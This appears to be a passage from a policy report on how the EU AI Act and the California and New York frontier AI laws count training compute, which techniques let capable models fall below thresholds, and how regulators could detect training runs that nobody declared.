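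The hardware used for training provides a rough check on compute figures. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. Even in the faster 8-bit format, that cluster would need about 170 days at peak speed to perform 6.0 × 10^25 operations, or 14 months at a more realistic 40% of peak. Leading training runs usually take two to four months. At 40% of peak, the cluster could perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in less than a month.

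The Commission's guidelines define the formula for training compute using the "total number of model parameters", which is correct only for dense models, in which every parameter is active. The Commission limits the formula to those models, but a careless reader could also apply it to a mixture of experts. For a mixture of experts, the provider has to use the general method and count the operations in each pass.

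### What belongs in the total

The counts above cover little more than pre-training. The AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute, which under one of the Act's recitals includes compute for work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and gives examples of what they can leave out.

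SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
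| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | No explicit rule |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | No explicit rule |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No | No explicit rule |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | No explicit rule |
| Training the separate models whose weights went into a merged model | Yes | No explicit rule |
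| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No | No explicit rule |
| Training a reward model that grades answers | No | No explicit rule |

Where SB 53 has no explicit rule, developers must decide for themselves whether an item is part of the training run or a "material modification". Two companies could do the same work and reach different answers in good faith. SB 53 is clearer on number formats, because it counts both integer and floating-point operations.

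The Commission also counts compute more narrowly for the 10^23 threshold, which it uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. This count includes only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, so a model can have two different official totals.

#### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10. If the generating model and the new model each have N active parameters, and the developer keeps one token in ten, each token it keeps takes about 20N operations to generate and 6N to train on. Leaving out the generation would miss more than three-quarters of the compute.

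Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse. A company may buy such data without learning how much compute went into it, and it is hard to tell whether a model wrote a dataset. Their example is UltraFeedback, a dataset made with 17 models, many of them closed. But they concede that the recital explicitly includes synthetic data generation.

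As a compromise, the Commission exempts publicly accessible data. This spares developers from investigating the origin of everything on the internet, but it makes the count depend on whether somebody published the data, which has no bearing on how much the model learned from it.

#### Reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, counting only the updates to the model's parameters could greatly understate the training compute. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program that learned by playing against itself and searching through possible moves. Erben and colleagues put the search at about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move and the training on that move at 10^11, so counting only the training would miss 99.8% of the total.

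They would include the search because its results depend on the current state of the model and would be of little use for training another model. The Commission's general rule would include it too. But the rule leaves out the compute used to train a reward model, and that exclusion gets harder to justify as reward models get larger.

Some post-training adds almost nothing to the total. AllenAI, a research institute, used direct preference optimisation to train its Tülu 405B model to prefer better answers over worse ones. By the study's estimate, this took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the original model's training compute. The training raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Counting such work correctly matters little for the threshold, but a regulator should not assume that training with little compute barely changes what a model can do.

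#### Failed runs

The European Commission lets providers leave experiments out of the compute count if they only teach the staff something. Erben and colleagues agree and compare these experiments to the published research that every developer relies on. This excludes much of the compute used in development, but the threshold is supposed to indicate what one model can do, and an abandoned experiment adds nothing to that model's weights.

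How to count a run that crashes partway is less clear, and the Commission has no specific rule for it. Developers save copies of the model during training and restart from the latest one. The work up to that copy is part of the finished model, so under the general rule it should count. The work done between that copy and the crash is lost, but a hardware count will include it unless the developer subtracts it.

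#### Merged models

A developer can train several models and average their weights into one. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that go into the merged model. Erben and colleagues sensibly add that compute shared by those models should be counted only once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, uses another 10^24 FLOP on each of three specialised versions, and merges them. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, rather than the 2.7 × 10^25 that would result from counting the base model three times.

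They suggest a more lenient rule when a developer assembles a mixture of experts from existing models. Only the largest model would count, so ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26. They argue that combining models does not necessarily create new abilities, but admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission chose the stricter approach and includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds in.

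#### Fine-tuning after release

The guidelines treat the large pre-training run and everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model, so its training compute can keep growing after release. If a provider releases a model trained with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and spends another 6 × 10^23 on updates over the following year, the model crosses the EU threshold and the provider has to notify the Commission. A provider might dispute counting those updates, because the recital mentions only work done "prior to deployment". Separate rules apply when another company does the fine-tuning.

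### Declaring the total

The European Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, they have at most two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, they must keep tracking the compute they use and expect to use, and notify the Commission if it becomes clear that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source models are not exempt from this duty.

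Estimating in advance means putting planned figures into the same two formulas. Suppose a company reserves 10,000 H100 chips for 60 days and expects to achieve 40% of their peak speed:

(10,000 × 60 × 86,400) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If the company plans a model with 200 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the 6ND formula gives 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates from the two plans agree, and the company has to notify. It states the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it calculated it, including any approximations.

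The company does not know all this at once. Erben and colleagues lay out a typical timeline:

| Stage | Time before training | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months | Available chips, approximate model size |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months | Design, rough parameter count, amount of data |
| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks | Tested design and a better compute estimate |
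| Committing the chips | Up to 2 weeks | Final configuration and training plan |

They prefer the last of these stages as the trigger, because the estimate is reliable by then and the company has not yet spent most of the compute. But under the two-week limit, a company that commits its chips a few days before training could notify the regulator after the run has begun. If the regulator needs time to prepare, the law should require notification before training starts.

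An early notice contains little information about risk because the model does not exist yet. The study therefore suggests further reports when training ends and when the model is final. It also recommends collecting more detail than the Commission asks for, such as the number and type of chips, the share of peak speed they are expected to reach, and the planned length of the run. With these figures, an official could redo the calculation instead of trusting the reported total.

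SB 53 also counts planned compute. A company that has started training becomes a frontier developer if it "intends to use" enough compute to cross 10^26, even if it has used only a fraction of that. It therefore has to estimate the total in advance too, but it doesn't have to send the estimate to the state.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking these rules. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. Llama 3.1 405B is one of them.

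### Contesting the presumption of systemic risk

A provider whose model is above the EU threshold can argue that the model is an exception. It sends its arguments with its notification and bears the burden of proof. The provider mainly has to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission wants to see test results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to describe the design, data and training methods as well. It also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so an exception is easier to argue for at 1.2 × 10^25 operations than at 8 × 10^25.

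At this stage, safety measures do not keep a model from being classified as posing systemic risk. If a provider argues that its filters prevent misuse, the Commission will treat the model as one that poses systemic risk and has some protection against it. This is sensible, because the Commission would otherwise have to judge the safeguards before the provider was required to test them.

Filing the arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission plans to reject them, it must send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can later designate the model on other grounds.

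A company that notifies before training has to rely on forecasts from smaller models to argue that its new model will be unremarkable, because nobody has tested the new model yet. The company may be unable to prove this even if it is correct.

The comparison with the most advanced models also changes over time. A new model with GPT-4's abilities would have been close to the frontier in 2023 but would be far behind it now, so its provider would have a good case. This keeps the Commission from spending time on outdated models, but it has the same weakness as Hooker's proposal to audit the top tenth each year, since a dangerous model can drop out once others overtake it.

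### How a wrong count would show

The simplest check is to compare the results of the two methods. Suppose a provider declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its records show 20 million H100-hours of training in the 16-bit format. Even at 20% of peak speed, the bottom of the usual range, those chips would have performed 1.4 × 10^25 operations. The provider would have to explain what else the chips were doing or why they ran so slowly. The explanation may be innocent, since the hardware count includes repeated calculations that the Commission lets providers leave out.

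This check catches large errors much better than small ones. Erben and colleagues give a more than tenfold gap as an example of an implausible difference, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. If a provider used 1.3 × 10^25 and declared 9 × 10^24, the gap would be well within that range, and the regulator would need the records behind the estimate to find the error. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something fails about every half hour, so the study recommends asking for averages instead of a log for every chip.

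Regulators can also check declared compute against energy use, which the AI Act requires providers to document. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so for Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours, the chips alone would have used at most about 22 gigawatt-hours. If a provider's electricity use implied twice the chip-hours it had declared, the regulator would have good reason to ask why, although cooling and other equipment also use power. If the provider rented its chips, the cloud company's bills would show how many and for how long.

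If a model does much better on tests than others with the same declared compute, its provider may have left some compute out of the declaration. The provider may instead have found a better method, or trained the model on questions similar to those in the tests. A surprising score is therefore a good reason to request the records, but it is weak evidence that the declaration is false.

Most of these checks use documents that the provider supplies. Erben and colleagues point out that comparing these documents cannot reliably expose fraud, because a provider could falsify the chip-hours, token count and energy figures so that they agree. Several people would have to keep quiet about the fraud, so protecting employees who report it is a useful addition to these checks.

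California might not notice if a company undercounts its training compute. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a company that, by its own count, has never started a training run above 10^26 operations does not consider itself a frontier developer. It files nothing under the law, so the state has no declared total to check.

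## Capable models built with less counted compute

Even an accurate count of training compute can understate what a model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ways this happens. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, reuse one model to train another, expand a small model into a larger one, or spend more inference compute on each request. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, is a form of reuse that raises its own legal problems.

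Pistillo and Villalobos call these potential loopholes, but a developer who uses them isn't necessarily trying to evade the law. The best-known case of a leading model with a low compute count has a commercial explanation.

### GPT-5 and reasoning training

OpenAI used roughly a hundred times more compute for each new generation of GPT models until GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at useful tasks such as coding and search. The exact totals are uncertain.

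Post-training explains this. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Then they worked out how to scale up reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning and related methods to teach a model to solve problems in steps. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and far cheaper. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, so tripling pre-training would add $400 million and tripling post-training would add $4 million.

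Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training lets a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance:

Without reasoning training: $200 million + $2 million = $202 million

With reasoning training: $20 million + $2 million = $22 million

The tenfold figure is rough, since it comes from limited data and varies from one test to another.

A joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compares GPT-4o with o1, which had undergone reasoning training. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The article estimates that the extra training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and argues that the same amount of further pre-training would have barely changed the scores. But it is not certain that OpenAI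 built o1 from GPT-4o. o1 also uses more compute when it answers, so training didn't produce the whole gain.

An operation used for reasoning training can achieve more than one used for pre-training, because the base model already has the knowledge and only has to learn to apply it. The advantage should shrink as developers exploit it, since once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, tripling it greatly increases the total. Epoch AI thought the rapid growth in reasoning training could not last much more than a year. In September 2025 it forecast that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

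OpenAI had good business reasons for its choice. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. If the old trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, experiments and training data than OpenAI could spare while its competitors were gaining on it.

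Avoiding regulation is a weaker explanation. By August 2025, President Trump had revoked the federal order and California had not yet enacted SB 53, so no American law used the 10^26 threshold. The one public estimate for GPT-5, 3 × 10^25, is well above the European threshold.

GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if the experiments behind it are included. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The compute counted toward a per-model threshold can therefore fall while the company's total effort rises, which is an argument for also looking at company spending.

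### Evasion and ordinary engineering

Techniques that lower a model's counted compute usually save money too, so a regulator can rarely infer a motive from the design. A choice that disadvantages the developer and makes sense only because of the threshold would be better evidence of evasion. For example, a company might repeatedly stop training just below the threshold even though its own forecasts showed that continuing would be worthwhile. Internal messages could also establish the motive.

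Motive should affect penalties, but it is a bad test of which models to cover. The rules have to work for companies that never intended to evade them, because those will be the majority.

### Fine-tuning an existing model

Fine-tuning takes little compute because the weights already contain general abilities, and it usually improves particular skills without raising general ability much. At the end of 2024, the Hugging Face website listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. A law that treated each modified version as a new model would overwhelm the regulator with harmless cases.

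Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest adding fine-tuning to the total only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They wanted the smallest increase that reliably improves a model. In the data from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, loss varies by about 1% through chance, so they looked for a 2% improvement. If loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute, the required increase is:

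0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4% more compute

The 15% line is much less precise than it looks because it depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, the same 2% improvement would take about 50% more compute.

The 15% line also relies on loss, which is a poor guide to particular skills. If the joint article's estimate is right, the training that turned GPT-4o into o1 would fall below the line, even though it hugely improved the model's mathematics. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite research in which fine-tuning with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute greatly improved performance on some tasks. A percentage threshold can separate extensive retraining from routine customisation, but it doesn't cover a small amount of training in a dangerous skill.

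If the weights are public, an expert can often recognise a fine-tuned model, because its design and most of its weights closely match the original's. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, a regulator would need the training records. A run that starts from an existing model has a low loss from its first steps, whereas one that starts from random weights has a high loss at first because the model predicts almost at random.

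When the original developer does the fine-tuning, regulators can simply count that compute toward the threshold, as the EU, California and New York do. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns developers that post-training could push a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not.

### The EU's one-third rule

Fine-tuning by a different company is harder to handle because someone must decide which company owes the duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this line. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, points out that the one-third line does not apply to the original provider's own later training.

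The table shows the rule applied to two open-weight models whose training compute is fairly well known, Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) and DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP).

| Original model | Compute another company adds (FLOP) | Share of original | Does that company become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3% | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.2 × 10^25 | 32% | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.5 × 10^25 | 39% | Yes |
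| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 20% | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 36% | Yes |

A new provider has to document only its own modification, including the data it added, unless the model it modified has systemic risk, as the EU presumes Llama 3.1 405B does. The new provider then takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

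If a company does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a substitute threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives this threshold as one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. For Llama, the substitute would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold based on its actual compute. This stricter test gives a company a reason to find out the original model's compute.

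The second row of the table shows that a company can add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training to Llama without becoming a provider, even though a new model trained with that much compute would be above the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. The improved Llama would very likely be more capable than the new model. The bigger the original model, the more training another company can add without becoming responsible for the improved version.

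The 20% case is based on R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning that took about one-fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, by the joint article's estimate. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. If another company had trained DeepSeek's base model this way, the one-third rule would not have made that company a provider.

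Several small modifications can also add up. If three companies in turn added 10^24 FLOP each to DeepSeek-V3, its total compute would nearly double, to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, even though no company added as much as a third. Lowering the percentage or measuring all changes since the last documented version would help, but neither would catch a dangerous specialisation that takes little compute.

### Distillation and New York's abandoned clause

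A student model can learn efficiently from a teacher because the teacher's outputs contain more information than ordinary text. In classic distillation, the student learns from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, not just from the token that came next. Producing the student takes compute to train the teacher, run the teacher to generate training data, and train the student. Most rules count only the last of these. The EU also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

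The reported savings vary widely. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train, according to the joint article. Pistillo and Villalobos use a factor of ten as a working figure, partly because several students were about a tenth of their teachers' size. But a smaller student doesn't necessarily take proportionally less compute to train, and some students, including DistilBERT, are slightly less capable than their teachers.

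Distillation only works if somebody has first trained a good teacher model. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth. Developers use distillation mainly because a smaller model is faster and cheaper to run.

The legal problem arises when the teacher is above the threshold and the student is below it. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by Harned from the law firm Fenwick, describes a company that never markets or uses its teacher in the EU and sells only a student that is nearly as capable there. In California, training such a teacher makes the company a frontier developer, but the student needs no transparency report. Regulators would have trouble detecting the link between the two models from outside the company. Unusually strong results for the student's size would be one clue, and phrasing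 and mistakes that resemble another model's might be a second.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original text of the RAISE Act that New York passed, treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if training the distilled model used more than $5 million of compute. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause lowered the compute threshold for these models by a factor of about fourteen.

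Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed both the cost test and the distillation rule, as Cooley confirms. The new definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and does not mention distillation.

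The distillation clause seems to have disappeared because California's law didn't have one. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version adopted California's approach to which models the law covers. There is no sign that lawmakers examined the clause and found it unworkable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's general complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

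The clause had weaknesses, though. It applied only to "supervised learning" that produced a smaller model with "similar or equivalent" capabilities. A developer could have argued that its student model was slightly too weak to qualify, or that using a teacher model to grade answers in reinforcement learning did not count as supervised learning. The duties also fell only on companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, so a startup that distilled a competitor's model for $6 million would have produced a frontier model without having any duties under the act. The clause would mainly have covered the smaller models of companies that were already large.

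A new version should apply whenever a developer makes substantial use of a covered model's outputs in training, regardless of the method or the size of the model being trained. It would still need a minimum cost, because a great deal of text on the internet now comes from AI models and almost every new model is trained on some of it.

### Other kinds of reuse and model expansion

Pistillo and Villalobos discuss two other kinds of reuse, both from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a new program learns from a trained program's demonstrations but can surpass it. One kickstarting experiment needed about a tenth of the usual training steps. Reincarnation starts a new training run from the results of an earlier one. Researchers reported that this took 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier program and 2 to 5 times less to beat it. These experiments did not involve large language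 models, so the same savings may not be available at the frontier.

Model expansion uses a small trained model as part of a larger one. The new parameters start out untrained, but the whole model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Reported compute savings range from 20% to 76%. The highest figure comes from an image model, and the language models in these studies were small. The developer needs a suitable small model to start from, and the expanded model takes more compute to run than the small one.

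A law can solve part of the problem by adding the two training runs together. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and expands it with another 6 × 10^24. Each run is below the EU threshold, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25, so the EU's cumulative rule would probably cover the model.

To correct for the efficiency gain itself, Pistillo and Villalobos would roughly halve the threshold for expanded models, or cut it to a fifth to be cautious. They would divide it by ten for reused models, including distilled ones. Nobody has tested these discounts on frontier models. Two equally capable models would also face different thresholds if one developer saved compute through expansion and the other through better data. Lowering the threshold for all models as training becomes more efficient would be fairer and easier to administer.

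### Inference compute

A developer can also improve a model's answers without changing its weights, by using more compute when it runs. The model might reason for longer, or produce a thousand answers from which a checking program picks the best. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where recognising a correct answer is often easier than finding one.

Pistillo and Villalobos report that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute on a request can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. For most tasks, the gains then level off. In mathematics and coding they continue, and 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

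For a popular product, the running costs soon cancel the saving. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 and makes up the difference with a thousand times the usual inference compute. A model of that size normally needs about 10^11 FLOP per token, so each token of the final answer now takes 10^14. The developer saved about 10^26 in training, which pays for:

10^26 ÷ 10^14 = 10^12 tokens

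After a trillion tokens, the developer has saved nothing. A service with a hundred million users would reach that total once each had received 10,000 tokens, perhaps 15 pages. But a company that used the model internally to look for flaws in a few hundred important programs might never reach it. Heavy inference is therefore most attractive for specialised and internal work, which outsiders are also least likely to see. In a public product, high prices and slow answers would partly reveal heavy inference.

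Tools and combinations of models have a similar effect. Claude Code, an Anthropic product, makes a Claude model much more useful for programming by connecting it to other software. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers combined six open models and beat GPT-4o on a test of how well models follow instructions. The test is a poor measure of danger, but the result shows that a law can miss a capable system because each model in it falls below the threshold.

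*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, finds that current compute thresholds ignore inference compute. The EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code for frontier AI, which the survey compares, attach no duty to it. The definitions in California and New York don't include it either. Some laws do require developers to assess how people use a model once it is above a threshold. But they don't cover a model that stays below the threshold and becomes dangerous only when someone runs it with a large amount of compute.

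Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. In the example above, the 10^24 model would count as 10^26. But the conversion rate differs by task, and the developer of an open-weight model may never find out how much inference compute people use.

The original RAISE Act took a more practical approach. It required a large developer's safety plan to describe tests of whether someone could make the model more dangerous by running it with "increased computational resources", combining it with other software, or using it to create another frontier model. These tests rightly addressed inference, but they applied only to models that were already covered, so models below the threshold would still have gone untested. The amended act has no equivalent requirement.

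Ansari rates 20 mechanisms that regulators could use after training to monitor inference, verify what a deployer is running, and enforce limits. For 15 of them, the basic technology is already in commercial use. Cloud companies, for example, already serve many inference requests, so a government could extend customer checks and record-keeping to inference. This would be harder than for training, because the regulator would face huge numbers of small, often automated requests instead of a few long jobs. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude more on users' privacy.

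Ansari acknowledges that a commercial product may not be a reliable safeguard. The ratings assume a cooperative company and a user of low or medium skill. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a government that wants to hide what it is running, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model. The survey also rates the mechanisms for commercial services, so they largely don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines. A second reviewer rechecked only seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five, so the count of 15 is mostly one researcher's judgment.

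### Counting a model's ancestry

A broader remedy is to count the compute behind every earlier model that contributed to the new one. This works well for inherited weights. If company B fine-tunes company A's model, the total for B's version is A's training compute plus B's. The calculation requires only a record of where the weights came from and how much compute went into them, not an estimate of how much the fine-tuning helped. A law could require developers to publish the total with any open-weight model.

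Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's makes less sense for distillation. If training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the sum would put a student above every threshold even if it had learned from only a few pages of the teacher's text. A yes-or-no test with a minimum cost like New York's is better here.

The law must also specify who owes the duties. Under the amended RAISE Act, compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning counts toward whether a model is a frontier model. But the act places its duties on frontier developers, defined as those who have "used, or intend[] to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that adds 10^24 operations to somebody else's model of 1.2 × 10^26 therefore seems to have a frontier model without being a frontier developer. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune these models to check whether the law applies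 to them, so the point is evidently unsettled.

### Capability tests as a backstop

A small model with an unusual capability will fall below a compute threshold however the compute is counted, so a law also needs a way to cover models based on what they can do. Harned notes that the AI Act might still cover the student model in his example, because the EU can classify a model by its test results as well as its compute.

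An early draft of California's SB 1047 tried to cover capable models built with less counted compute. Its clause on similar capabilities applied to any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Fixing the year was a good idea because the standard would not rise as the best models improved. But no known model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so developers would have had no known model to compare theirs with. A list of named models and their scores would have been easier to apply.

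The tests should measure the model as people will actually use it, with tools and a large inference budget. A model that fails a hacking test on its first attempt may pass if it has a thousand attempts and a program that checks the results. Testers can try several budgets and see whether the score is still rising at the largest one. If it is, the regulator should expect a determined user to get better results than the testers did.

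To decide which models below the threshold need these tests, a regulator could use cheap public benchmarks to look for those that perform as well as covered models. It could also start with models that were derived from a covered model, since their developers will usually know about the connection. This screening would miss some models with a narrow ability that ordinary benchmarks don't measure.

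### Does less compute mean a weaker model?

Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that a developer who trains with less compute gets a weaker model, which is true if everything else stays the same. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, uses eight Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months to estimate how performance rises with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which the post says had ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, performed at least as well as that trend predicted. More compute still helped, but researchers had found ways to get similar gains with less of it.

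The reply fails when the methods differ, as they did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It also fails when a model benefits from compute that the law counts toward another model, as in distillation, or does not count at all, as with inference. The reply concerns general ability, but the danger may come from one skill. A developer might accept a model that writes worse essays if it is just as good at finding security flaws.

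A more modest version of the reply is that the best methods also work on larger models, so the most capable models should still be those trained with the most compute. The joint article predicts that this will continue. Yet the very largest models were often not the best in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year.

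Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so three times that is 6 × 10^25. Most leading models of that period would therefore have been below the 10^26 threshold that three American states now use, and Sam McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's 2026 models suggests that this has not entirely changed. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would still cover a model after a larger cut in compute. A model at 6 × 10^25 would stay just above it if trained with a fifth of the compute, but a tenfold reduction, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning training, would take it below.

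## Finding large training runs that nobody declared

The laws in Europe and the American states rely on developers to count their own training compute and report when they cross a threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking that developers have disclosed every relevant run. If a company doesn't report a run, the regulator has to learn about it from another source.

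| Source | What it can reveal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Cloud companies keep them for billing; a US duty to check customers covers only those tied to China and other restricted countries |
| Register of large clusters | Where a large run could take place | US reporting duty revoked in January 2025 |
| Chip sales and locations | Who owns the chips and roughly where they are | US export licences in force; location checks for exported chips pending in Congress |
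| Electricity and heat | That a large data centre is running | Usable now for large sites |
| Employees | What the company did and what it knew | Some protection under SB 53; US rewards for reporting chip smuggling passed only by the Senate |
| Published models | Roughly how much compute a released model took | Researchers already publish estimates |
| Inspections and audits | The machines and records on a site | Technically ready; California has proposed compulsory verification |
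| Chips that record their own use | Which models a chip trained, and with how much compute | Research |

### Cloud records and cluster registers

A cloud company's records show how many chips were used and for how long, how they were connected, and how much power they drew. The April review rates these records "currently deployable", the highest grade on its four-point scale. A regulator could have cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reaches, say, half the legal threshold.

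Software can also estimate from power and network activity whether a job is AI training. In cooperative tests, it was right 95% of the time across ten model designs. But if training jobs are rare, most of the jobs it flags can be something else. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 large jobs are AI training, and the software is 95% accurate on both kinds. It will flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so about five out of six flags will be wrong. Nobody has systematically tested its accuracy when customers disguise their work.

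A customer can also divide a run among several providers, each of which sees only its own part, much as people split bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. Providers would have to share customer information to detect the full run. Cloud records don't cover a developer that owns its data centres.

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes two attempts to make customer checks compulsory. SB 1047 would have required checks on customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, and the Commerce Department proposed its own rule in 2024, but neither is in force.

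A narrower American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a company headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That many running for a year at 40% of peak speed would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, which happens to be just under the EU threshold.

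According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule deals with splitting by adding up the computing power of linked sites that share resources or balance work between them. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may also need to find out about their customers' customers and how they use the capacity.

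The rule doesn't apply to an American or European company that trains a model for itself, and it may not last in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside the export rules. Still, a legislature that wanted general customer checks could copy the clause on linked sites.

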